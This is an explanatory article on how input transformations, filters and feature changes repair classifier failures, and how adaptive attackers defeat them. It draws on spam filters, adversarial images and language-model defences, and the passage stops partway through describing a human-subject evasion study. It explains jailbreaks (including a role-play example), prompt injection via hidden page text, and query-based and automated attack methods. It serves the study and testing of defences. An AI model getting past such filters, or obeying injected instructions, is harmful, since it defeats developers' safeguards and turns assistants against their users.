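# Repairing machine learning failures by changing inputs and features, and how the repairs fare against adaptive attackers

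## How machine learning systems fail, and the repairs made to inputs and features

In machine learning, an engineer supplies examples and a training procedure adjusts a program's internal numbers, called weights, until the program fits the examples. The resulting model can sort email, name the object in a photograph or carry on a conversation. Some of its mistakes follow patterns. For example, it may misidentify objects in photographs taken in fog, or misclassify emails in which someone has spelled a drug's name with stray full stops. An engineer who finds such a pattern can retrain the model, or she can leave the weights alone and change what reaches the model by cleaning up the photograph, removing the full stops or rejecting the email. Changes to what reaches the model, made after a failure is discovered, are input-level repairs. Engineers have relied on them since the early spam filters,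 and spammers and other opponents have looked for ways round them for nearly as long.

### From input to decision

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate". It measures features of the input (whether a certain word occurs, how bright a certain pixel is), combines the measurements into a score, and compares the score with a threshold to choose the label.

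The programmer Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter simple enough to work through by hand. Its features are words and other fragments of text. Graham counted how often each one occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and from the counts calculated a probability p that an email containing it is spam. For a new message the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie farthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

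P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₁₅)]

A message counts as spam if its combined spam probability is above 0.9. In Graham's mail, the word "madam" had a spam probability of 0.99 and "shortest" had one of about 0.047. A message containing both words and otherwise only neutral ones scores 0.83 and gets through. Adding "promotion", also at 0.99, raises the score to 0.998.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Lowd and Meek explain in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that a filter of this family is then equivalent to a list of feature weights and a threshold. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, which are positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail. Anyone who can guess some words with negative weights can therefore lower a message's score by adding them to it.

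An image classifier starts from pixel values, about 150,000 of them for a 224-by-224 colour image, and a neural network computes further features from these in successive layers. A language model returns text instead of a label, but complying with a request or refusing it is still a decision about an input, so much of the same analysis applies.

In the spam filter, the word weights show which change would move the score most. A neural network has no single list of this kind, so an attacker uses the gradient instead. For a given input, the gradient contains one number per input value, which measures how fast the output would change if that value rose slightly. Together, these numbers give the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output most. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes an attacker who starts with a picture of an airplane,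 finds the direction that increases the probability of "cat", and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses arithmetic to explain why a small change to the input can be enough to fool a model. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n input values, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε. The attacker does best by raising every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every value that has a negative weight by ε. If the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n. With 150,000 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score moves by 10.5. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. If the weights are all of equal size, the noise typically shifts the score by about 0.03.

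Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the arithmetic to carry over. Their attack takes one step along the sign of the gradient:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here η is the change to the image, and J is the measure of error that training normally reduces. The attacker increases it.

### Failures by chance and failures that someone looks for

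That gap between 0.03 and 10.5 is the reason to separate two kinds of failure. Some failures happen by accident. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, assembled fifteen kinds of image damage, including camera shake, snow, fog, sensor noise and loss of detail from JPEG compression, each at five strengths. For text, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added typing errors, split words and extra spaces to standard test questions. They checked that the questions still contained the information needed to answer them, and found that even large commercial language models lost accuracy. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports similar losses across languages, with larger losses on reasoning problems than on simple classification.

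Other failures occur because someone searched for them. Hendrycks and Dietterich express the difference in two formulas, for a classifier f, an input x and its correct label y. Corruption robustness is the average rate at which f(c(x)) = y when corruptions c are drawn at roughly their real-world frequency. Adversarial robustness is the minimum rate at which f(x + δ) = y over all changes δ smaller than some budget b. A repair can raise the average a great deal without raising the minimum. For example, a classifier that copes with ninety-nine fogs out of a hundred will do well in ordinary weather, but an attacker who can choose the fog will pick the one it fails on.

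The same change to an input can be an accident or an attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake sites that trick people into handing over passwords. The attackers in that study cropped, masked and blurred their images without optimising anything. A shaky hand can also blur an image by accident, but blurring is an attack when a fraudster chooses it because it gets a page past the detector.

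Three kinds of deliberately caused failure recur below. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, changing each pixel value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. People still see a panda, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

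A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. For example, a school might set a homework tutor to give hints and never full answers. A pupil could then get the answers by asking it to play a forgetful professor who reads the answer key aloud. NIST lists manual techniques such as role-play, writing the request in code, and translating it into a less common language. Attackers can also search for jailbreaks automatically, using gradients much as they do with images.

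In a *prompt injection* the user is the victim. Instructions hidden in material that the model reads turn it from the user's task. Someone asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page, the page contains a line in white letters on a white background telling AI assistants to praise a certain brand of flour, and the summary praises the flour. (NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, where the user types the offending instructions.)

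### Four repairs

The most common repair is to transform every input before it reaches the model. If C is the trained classifier and g the transformation, the system computes C(g(x)) instead of C(x). *Shield* (2018), a defence for image classifiers, gives the aim as C(g(x′)) = C(x), where x′ is an attacked image made from a clean image x. One such transformation is rounding. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) describes reducing each pixel value to 3 bits, which leaves 8 levels of brightness instead of the usual 256. Each new level covers 32 of the old ones, so if an attacker changes a pixel from 100 to 102, both values round to the same level and the change is removed. A change from 127 to 128 crosses a boundary between levels, and rounding makes it larger. The equivalent for text is to have another model paraphrase the user's prompt, which is meant to preserve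 the meaning but remove the attacker's exact wording.

Some defences randomise the input so that the attacker cannot predict exactly what the model will receive. *Shield* divides an image into eight-by-eight-pixel blocks and compresses each one at a JPEG quality drawn at random from four settings. SmoothLLM, a method for language models that NIST describes, makes several copies of a prompt, changes each at random, runs them all and aggregates the outputs. The assumption is that random edits will damage an attack string more than a legitimate question.

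A filter accepts or rejects an input without changing it. When spammers began sending their messages as images, one response was to compute a hash of each known spam image, a short fingerprint of the file, and block images whose fingerprints matched (Biggio and Roli, 2017, *Wild Patterns*). A simple filter for text measures perplexity, which is how improbable a passage is under a language model. It rejects text with high perplexity, such as the strings of jumbled characters that automated attacks often produce, and accepts ordinary sentences, which have low perplexity.

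The remaining repair changes the features. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal for spam filters to ignore common words, or to pull their probabilities to 0.5, because a spammer can easily guess which words these are. In Graham's formula, a word at 0.5 multiplies both products equally, so it doesn't affect the result. For images, Biggio and Roli mention spam filters that measured low-level visual properties of a picture instead of the words in it. This repair can overlap with retraining, because making a word neutral leaves the rest of the model unchanged, but a new feature needs a fitted weight. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* examines a problem with dropping features when an attacker can swap one word for a synonym.

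### Why these repairs come first

The main alternative to changing inputs and features is to change the model. Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues made practical with their fast attack, generates adversarial examples during training and penalises errors on them as well as on clean inputs. As the weights change, it generates new examples against the current model. Rounding the inputs, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged, so any perturbation that survives the rounding still causes the same mistakes. For spam filters, the equivalent of adversarial training is to retrain often on recent mail.

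Another alternative is to check the output. NIST describes systems in which a separate model checks the main model's answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. This can catch a dangerous answer even when the prompt looked innocent. But it works only when the failure is visible in the output, and the label "gibbon", for example, doesn't show whether the picture contained a gibbon.

People usually try input-level repairs first because they take little work and computation. *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists the huge amount of computation required as a growing concern about adversarial training, along with overfitting to the particular attack used. A rounding step, by contrast, needs a few lines of code and no training data. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) adds that transformations combine easily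 with other defences, and describes one that works as an external module in front of a model already in use. External modules matter most to people who do not own the model. A hospital that rents a language model over the internet cannot change the weights, but it can reword or refuse prompts from its staff and patients.

Even repairs that take little effort have drawbacks. NIST notes that paraphrasing every prompt takes extra computation and can make answers worse, and SmoothLLM has to run the model several times for each question. Filters also reject some harmless inputs, called false positives. Graham estimated that for most users losing a legitimate email was ten times as bad as receiving a spam, and he found that he lost more legitimate email as he made his hand-written rules stricter.

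### How spammers answered the filters

Those hand-written rules were appealing because they were quick to write. Graham noticed that spam often opened with "Dear Friend" and that he could screen it out with "about one line of code". Such rules worked at first. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* described in some detail the contest that followed between spammers and filter writers, while it was still under way.

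The earliest filters looked for giveaway subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and later ones scanned the body for words like "viagra". Spammers began to write "v.ia.g.ra" and to split words with invented formatting tags. Mail programs don't display these tags, so the recipient saw a normal word while the filter found only fragments. Some filter makers responded with a transformation, stripping the punctuation and bogus tags before scanning, and with a new feature, counting their presence as evidence of spam. Spammers also added common English words and nonsense to upset the word statistics. According to Biggio and Roli, they moved the whole sales pitch into an attached picture in 2005. Filter makers countered with fingerprints of known images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the pictures in random noise, and filter makers followed with filters based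 on visual features.

Graham (2003) argued in *So Far, So Good* that most of the spammers' tricks made spam easier to catch. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" one of 0.9998, because honest people hardly ever write the latter. The only trick he expected to work was rewriting the pitch in neutral language, which takes effort and sells less. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled this tradeoff as a game in which the spammer loses utility with every feature he changes, and stops when the losses outweigh the benefit of getting through.

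Graham was judging mainly by his own mailbox, however, and much of the credit for his results belongs to retraining. His filter kept learning from whatever its user deleted as spam, so each new misspelling soon counted against the next spammer who tried it. A fixed rule can't adapt this way, and Graham himself had compared most earlier antispam techniques to pesticides that breed resistant insects.

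The spammers were using adaptive attacks, the term Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) use in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* for attacks designed to target a particular defence. The filter makers generally learned of each new trick only after it had reached people's inboxes. Biggio and Roli advise developers to act as attackers themselves before the system goes into use.

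## Adaptive attackers and how a repair should be tested

A developer who attacks her own system before release, as Biggio and Roli advise, has to decide what the attacker wants, what he knows about the repair and how long he can keep trying. Depending on these choices, the same repair may stop nearly every attack or almost none.

### The attacker's problem

The defender moves first. She chooses a model and a repair and puts them into use, and the attacker then looks for the input that serves him best against that combination. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* sets out his task as an optimisation problem, which in slightly different notation is:

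minimise c(x′, x) over all inputs x′ for which F(x′) = pass

Here x is the input the attacker would send if there were no filter, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and x′ is an altered version of it. F is the whole system, including the repair. "Pass" stands for whatever outcome he wants: the spam filter delivers the message, the image classifier gives a wrong label, or the language model complies. The cost c(x′, x) is what he loses by sending x′ instead of x. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, used a simple cost that adds up the changes to the n features:

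c(x′, x) = a₁|x′₁ − x₁| + a₂|x′₂ − x₂| + … + aₙ|x′ₙ − xₙ|

Each xᵢ is one feature (for example, 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if absent), and aᵢ is how much changing that feature hurts the attacker.

Graham's filter blocks the earlier email with the words "madam", "promotion" and "shortest". Suppose the spammer loses 5 units of value by cutting "promotion", because the word is part of his pitch, and 1 unit for each irrelevant word he adds. Cutting "promotion" gets the message through but loses him 5 units. Adding one more word as innocent as "shortest" lowers the score only to 0.96, still above the threshold of 0.9. Adding two lowers it to 0.54 and loses him 2 units, so he will add the two words and keep "promotion".

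The attacker may also have limits. *Feature Cross-Substitution* gives him a query budget, because each test of a spam filter means sending real mail, and a cost budget, which limits how much he can alter a message before it is no longer worth sending. For images, the second limit is usually a perturbation budget, which caps the size of the change to the pixels.

An attack is adaptive when the F in this problem is the repaired system. A static attacker solves the problem for some other system, often the model without its repair, and then tries the answer on the repaired system. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach a language model, distinguishes three attackers. The first doesn't know there is a defence, the second knows there is one but not which rewriting rule it uses, and the third knows the rule and can optimise against it. The designers tested fixed attacks,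 which correspond to the first attacker, and state that they claim no robustness against the third.

### What the attacker can see

How well an attacker can search for an input that works depends on what he can see of the system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of access. With white-box access, he has the weights and can compute gradients to guide his search. At the next level, he can only send inputs and see the system's scores, such as the probability of each label. He can then estimate the gradient by making small changes to an input and watching how the scores change. At the lowest level, he sees only the final output, which for a spam filter is a single yes or no.

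An attacker can use a filter's yes-or-no verdicts to work out how to evade it. Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. He turns the blocked message into the delivered one, one feature at a time, and checks the verdict after each change. At some point the verdict flips, which shows that the feature he changed last carries weight in the filter. With n features, this takes at most n queries. If the features are continuous, he can then measure the other weights against this one by raising or lowering each feature until the verdict flips again. He then changes only the feature with the most weight relative to the penalty for changing it.

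Lowd and Meek proved that against a linear filter with continuous features, this method gets as close as the attacker likes to the smallest change that evades the filter, using only polynomially many queries. For filters that check only whether words are present, they gave a method that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes when all changes count equally. Finding the sign of every word's weight in such a filter is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases, but the attacker can succeed without the signs because he needs only one good message. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) extended the result to any classifier for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes.

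Testers should give the attacker as much access as possible, because a system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. The reverse does not hold, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out. Researchers have used "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for slightly different things, so these labels alone don't show what a test assumed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore proposes that the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm, and be able to query it.

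### Kerckhoffs's principle

The assumption that the attacker knows the repair comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that the system should not require secrecy and should do no harm if the enemy captured it. Only the key has to stay secret. An army can replace a captured key quickly, but if its security depends on a secret design, one captured machine compromises all the others of that type.

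*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies the principle to machine learning. The tester should assume that even an attacker who can't see the weights knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a limited amount of data secret, as long as the attacker can't easily work it out from the system's outputs. For example, a developer whose repair crops each image at random can publish the code, because the attacker still doesn't know where the next crop will fall.

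Companies often keep their filters secret, and it helps them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, accept that complex and partly secret defences have protected users from harmful content. But they object that outside researchers can't test such systems rigorously, and they point to other areas of security where this led to serious breaches. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer can still hide her filter from the public as long as she gives it to her testers and judges it by what they find.

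### Why a persistent attacker should be expected to succeed

These pieces combine into a general argument against relying on input-level repairs:

1. The model and the repair together form one function of an input that the attacker writes.
2. The attacker can search that function for inputs that suit him.
3. Some of the inputs within his reach defeat it.

Therefore he succeeds, at the cost of the search.

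Many tests of repairs have ignored the fact that the model and its repair form one function. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that compressed images of handwritten digits before classifying them. Its designers had made attack images for the classifier alone and shown that these stopped working after compression. Tramèr and colleagues treated the compression and the classifier as a single function and ran an existing attack on it unchanged. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a classifier with no defence.

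This premise fails if the attacker doesn't write the input. For example, a loan applicant can't alter a date of birth that the bank takes from a government register. Restricting what an attacker can write also helps. If a web form accepts only one of twenty options, the developer can test whether any of the twenty causes a failure.

Secrecy and query limits threaten the second premise, that the attacker can search. Lowd and Meek give an extreme case, a filter that delivers only two possible messages. An attacker who knows one and wants the other has to guess, and with 50 yes-or-no features there are about a quadrillion possibilities. No usable mail filter is that strict, but a service can close an account after ten suspicious prompts. The attacker may also be unable to tell when he has succeeded. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system that returns an ordinary-looking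 answer whether or not an injected instruction survived, so an attacker who sees only the answer has to infer from it whether the instruction survived. These obstacles slow down an individual attacker, but he can still open more accounts, or practise on a similar model of his own and transfer the attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues found that the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

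According to *Obfuscated Gradients*, a repair deserves very little credit for slowing an attacker's search, because robustness has not increased if finding an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues likewise give their attackers ample computing power, and say that a defence is not secure in the sense that a good cipher is if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. This is a sensible rule for testing whether a repair can be broken, but it doesn't tell us whether the repair is worth having, because a spammer who earns very little per message may not be able to afford ten times the computation.

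The remaining premise, that inputs which defeat the repair exist within the attacker's reach, is an empirical claim, and the main evidence for it is the field's track record. Rando and colleagues note that after a decade of research, resistance to small changes in pixels is still largely unsolved. A certified guarantee would prove the premise false for a stated threat model. Without one, a failed search may mean only that the attacker searched badly. The premise can also be true for some inputs and false for others. Tramèr and colleagues' best attack on a defence built from detectors cut its accuracy on attacked images from 55% to 37%, and longer searches lowered it by only about one more point. Many of the images in that 37% may have no successful attack within reach.

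### Repeated attempts

Searching need not involve any skill. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent, so that each has a 1% chance whatever happened before. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100, and 95% for 300. If the filter stops 99.9% of attempts, an attacker still needs only about 3,000 for a 95% chance of success, and a program can send that many quickly. The same filter can therefore have an attack success rate of 1% per attempt and 95% per goal, so a reported rate is of little use unless it is labelled as one or the other.

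An attacker may also be able to reuse a prompt that works. If the filter is a fixed program, a prompt that passed it once will pass it again until the developer notices and changes something. The attacker can post the prompt online, and anyone who copies it can then get past the filter, despite its 99% success rate.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it can be wrong in either direction. Sending the same prompt to a fixed filter a hundred times amounts to one attempt, and sending a hundred close paraphrases may not be much better. The 1% could also be an average over very different requests. If the filter always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the rest, an attacker with one particular request has a 1% chance however often he tries.

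An adaptive attacker is more likely to succeed than the formula suggests, because he learns from his failures. If his chance starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, he has a 99.8% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with 63% if it stays at 1%.

One image classifier that Tramèr and colleagues studied used random numbers internally and mislabelled even unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier made a mistake. These attempts were almost independent, so at a 5% error rate, 50 submissions would give a 92% chance of at least one mistake. Averaging over more random draws would have reduced the errors, but each classification would have taken more computation.

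Even a perfect score can't show that a defence's failure rate is zero. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker. A check on the model's responses, written as ordinary program code, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Even if the 15,000 attacks had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.02%, at 95% confidence. Zero failures on a list of 100 old prompts would be far weaker evidence, because it would be compatible with a rate of 3%.

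### Thirteen defences and their tests

Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no new defences against adversarial examples were tested against adaptive attackers in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. To find out whether these tests were good enough, they picked thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences to cover different ideas, then read each one's paper and code and designed attacks for it. They got past all thirteen using only well-known techniques.

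The table gives five of the results, all on a standard set of small colour photographs. Accuracy is the share of attacked images that the system still labels correctly. Some of these defences transform or filter inputs, and others change the model.

| Defence | Problem with the original test | Accuracy in that test | Accuracy after a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All (changes the network's internal units; here with adversarial training) | Short gradient attacks, and attacks transferred from another model | 50% | 0.16% |
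| Error-correcting codes (combines many classifiers) | Numerical errors spoiled the gradients | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup Inference (blends each input with other images) | Averaged the results of several failed attacks | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net (drops pixels at random and reconstructs the image) | Did not average over the randomness at each step | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one detector per class) | Tried to fool every detector when fooling one was enough | 30% | 11% |

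In two of these cases, the repair added almost nothing or did harm. The model behind Mixup Inference scored 42.5% without blending, so blending added 1.4 points. A version of ME-Net with adversarial training fell to 32%, although adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40%.

A sixth defence shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the attacker's effort alone. It combined several networks trained to disagree. Its designers reported 48% accuracy under attack, mostly because each attack stopped after only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack, also repeated, lowered it to zero.

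More effort alone did not defeat a filter called The Odds are Odd. The filter added random noise to every input and rejected those whose classifier scores shifted too far, because noise shifted the scores of attack images more than those of ordinary photographs. It caught 71.4% of attacks in the original test. Tramèr and colleagues worked out that standard attacks were easy to catch because some made the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong label, while others stopped so close to the border between two labels that a little noise moved the image back across it.

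So the attackers took an ordinary photograph of something else, recorded the classifier's scores for it, and altered their own image until the classifier gave it the same scores. The classifier was then as confident about the altered image as it was about the ordinary photograph. The filter caught 17% of these images. When the attackers also averaged over the noise during their search, the filter caught none.

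Some of the flawed tests contained warning signs. An attacker who may change an input without limit can always succeed by replacing it, yet even an unlimited attack sometimes failed in the original test of a filter for speech recognition, which suggested that the attack was faulty. The compression defence for handwritten digits reportedly kept over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed, although changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. Knowing about a defence should help an attacker, but the adaptive attack on one version of Mixup Inference did hardly better than an attack that ignored the defence.

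Tramèr and colleagues did not pick the thirteen defences at random, and they say that some of the underlying ideas may have merit. They argue more generally, in what they call an informal no-free-lunch theorem, that for any attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Testing a repair against known attacks is therefore only a basic check, even if those attacks were adaptive when their inventors used them on earlier defences. The main test has to be an attack designed for that repair, kept as simple as possible, and run until further effort stops helping.

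### Why language models are harder to test

Testers can follow that advice only if they can specify the attacker's problem. Rando and colleagues argue that each part of that problem is harder to specify for language models.

The condition F(x′) = pass is clear for an image classifier, because the label is either right or wrong. Whether a language model's reply is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, and non-experts can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Early studies checked the reply for particular phrases. Later ones mostly use another language model as the judge. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless to the attacker. A prompt that fools the tested model may also fool the judge. And a defence that contains a filter much like the judge will score almost perfectly, because the filter has already removed whatever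 the judge would flag.

The cost c(x′, x) is also hard to define for language models. Image researchers limit how much an attacker may change the input, because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog isn't an attack. But a dangerous reply is dangerous whatever the prompt was, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write, and no common limit at which to compare two defences. Some limit seems necessary, since asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied reveals no real weakness.

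Searching for an attack is also less reliable with text than with images. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly but can only replace a word with another word, and the effect on the reply is hard to predict. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a standard gradient-based attack, runs for 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Rando and colleagues agree with them that skilled people still found attacks that automated methods missed, so testers had no standard attack they could trust.

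Many testers responded by going back to static attacks. Nasr and colleagues say that testers usually reuse lists of old prompts or run a general-purpose attack with little computing power, and they consider this weaker than the testing in adversarial-example research a decade earlier. When they adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses* found that fixed lists were still the norm in 2026.

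*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses an alternative method, in which a second language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt. This method needs no access to the tested model's internals, and its prompts read like ordinary conversation instead of gibberish.

Rando and colleagues argue that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and put the answers together. They are responding to the view that jailbreaks are simpler to prevent than adversarial examples because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They acknowledge that prompt injection is a partial exception to their complaint that the problem has become harder, because the attacker's goal is often concrete. If the attacker wanted the assistant to send an email, the tester can check whether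 it did.

Companies also update their models without announcing it. If an attack works in March but fails in April, outsiders can't tell whether the developer made the model more robust or only blocked that one prompt.

Automated tools are closer to replacing hand-designed attacks than they were in 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues argued that none could. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code of published image defences, and the best agent succeeded against 21% of the real-world ones. A year later, AI agents devised algorithms that outperformed more than thirty existing methods of attacking language models. *Claudini* (2026) proposes making this kind of automated attack the minimum test for any new defence.

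## Removing, merging and restricting features

An adaptive test is easiest to follow when the repair only changes which features a classifier measures, because the effect on the score is simple arithmetic. Engineers often remove features, mostly for reasons unrelated to security. A spam filter with 20,000 word features and 5,000 training emails will give weight to words that appeared in two or three spam messages by chance. This is called overfitting, and it makes the filter perform worse on new mail. Dropping rare or uninformative words reduces overfitting and saves computation, often with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, cut a spam filter's vocabulary from more than 20,000 words to 500 without significantly reducing its accuracy.

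Engineers sometimes drop a feature because it misleads the classifier. For example, a missing author field can help a classifier tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones, but only because attackers don't bother to fill it in. Tong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, attribute such correlations to attackers' laziness and point out that they are easy to change. Dropping the feature stops the classifier from relying on a field that anyone can fill in, but it also removes evidence that would help catch attackers who still leave it blank.

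### Swapping one word for another

Suppose a spam filter blocks any message that scores above 2.5. Its weights are 2 for "money", 2 for "free", 1.5 for "cash" and 1.5 for "fr33". An engineer could keep all four words or only the two heaviest. She could also merge "money" with "cash" and "free" with "fr33", so that each pair becomes one feature with a weight of 2. The same four messages then score as follows:

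| Message | Two heaviest words only | All four words | Synonyms merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| free money | 4, blocked | 4, blocked | 4, blocked |
| free cash | 2, delivered | 3.5, blocked | 4, blocked |
| fr33 cash | 0, delivered | 3, blocked | 4, blocked |
| fr3e money | 2, delivered | 2, delivered | 2, delivered |

On old spam, the two-word filter may do as well as the others, because most spammers wrote "free money" before anything blocked it. Once spammers adapt, a single substitution defeats this filter. Keeping the words with smaller weights blocks both listed substitutions, but an unlisted spelling still gets past all three filters.

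Lowd and Meek's cost function misjudges this attacker. It charges for every word that appears or disappears, so replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) proposed an alternative, in which every feature i belongs to a class Fᵢ of features that can stand in for one another:

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ minⱼ aᵢ|x′ⱼ − xᵢ|

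The minimum is taken over the members j of Fᵢ whose values the attacker has changed. When he replaces "money" with "cash", the original value for "money" and the new value for "cash" are both 1, and the original value for "cash" and the new value for "money" are both 0. Both differences are therefore 0, and the swap has no cost. Deleting "money" without replacing it still has a cost. Real swaps have a small cost too, since "fr33 cash" looks less professional than "free money", but a formula that counts a synonym as two changes is less realistic. Under the older formula, a defender would conclude that many spammers had exhausted their budget when they could still make more changes.

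Li and Vorobeychik tested shorter feature lists on two email collections, Enron and Ling-spam, and on a set of internet advertisements. They ranked the features by how much their frequency differed between malicious and harmless items. Then they trained four kinds of classifier on the top-ranked features, using from 5 up to 1,000 for Enron, 500 for Ling-spam and 200 for the advertisements. They used an extension of Lowd and Meek's search to replace each malicious test item with the version an attacker would send.

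Without an attacker, the error was typically lowest at a moderate number of features, which is the number an engineer would normally choose. With an attacker, the best number tended to be higher under each cost formula tested. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error, and larger classes of substitutes increased the error further.

*Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) proposes feature selection as a defence against evasion, contrary to the view that defenders should keep more features. The analysis by Goodfellow and colleagues gives this some support. In it, an attacker who can slightly change all n inputs moves the score in proportion to n, so removing inputs reduces the attacker's effect. Whether removing features helps or hurts the defender probably depends on what limits the attacker. If the attacker can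 change every value a little, as with pixels, removing features can reduce how far the score moves. A spammer is limited by how many words he is willing to alter, and he can often evade a filter that uses fewer words by altering fewer of them.

### Merging equivalent features

Merging the synonyms, the simpler of Li and Vorobeychik's proposals, gives the best results in the table. They replaced each class of interchangeable words with a single feature that records whether any of those words is present. On the Enron emails, a classifier with merged features often made significantly fewer errors under attack than two earlier methods designed to resist adversaries. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, though even an ordinary classifier had a fairly low error rate there.

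Merging likely has a drawback, because it discards information. Graham's filter could use the misspelling "V1agra" as extra evidence of spam, but a filter that treats "V1agra" and "Viagra" as the same word cannot. So merging helps most against spammers who swap between words of similar weight, and it may benefit spammers whose misspellings made their messages easier to detect.

Merging features can also fail to block the changes an attacker makes, as it did in Hidost, a detector of malicious PDF files. A PDF is a tree of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, and an earlier detector, SL2013, checks which of 6,087 common paths through the tree a file contains. Hidost merges paths with the same or similar meanings, which leaves 961 features. Tong and colleagues attacked both detectors with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious file. EvadeML runs each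 new version in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, to check that it still does harm, and derives further versions from the most promising ones. SL2013 withstood the attack on 16 of 100 malicious files, and Hidost on only 2. Merging equivalent paths makes it useless to exchange one for another, but EvadeML could also insert objects from harmless files.

### People against a spam filter

Simulated attackers follow whatever cost function the researcher gives them. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) studied human attackers instead. They recruited 265 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who completed 482 tasks. In each task, the participant was shown one of ten spam or phishing emails and tried to rewrite it to pass a hidden filter while staying close to the original. Participants had 20 attempts per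 task, and the first five were for practice.

After each attempt, the participant learned whether the filter had blocked the email and, if not, its score. A blocked email scored zero, and an unblocked one scored 100 × e^(−1.5c), where c measured the changes to the email. Some tasks calculated c with the formula that counts every changed word, and others with the formula that doesn't penalize substitutions. Participants earned $1 to $5, depending on their best score.

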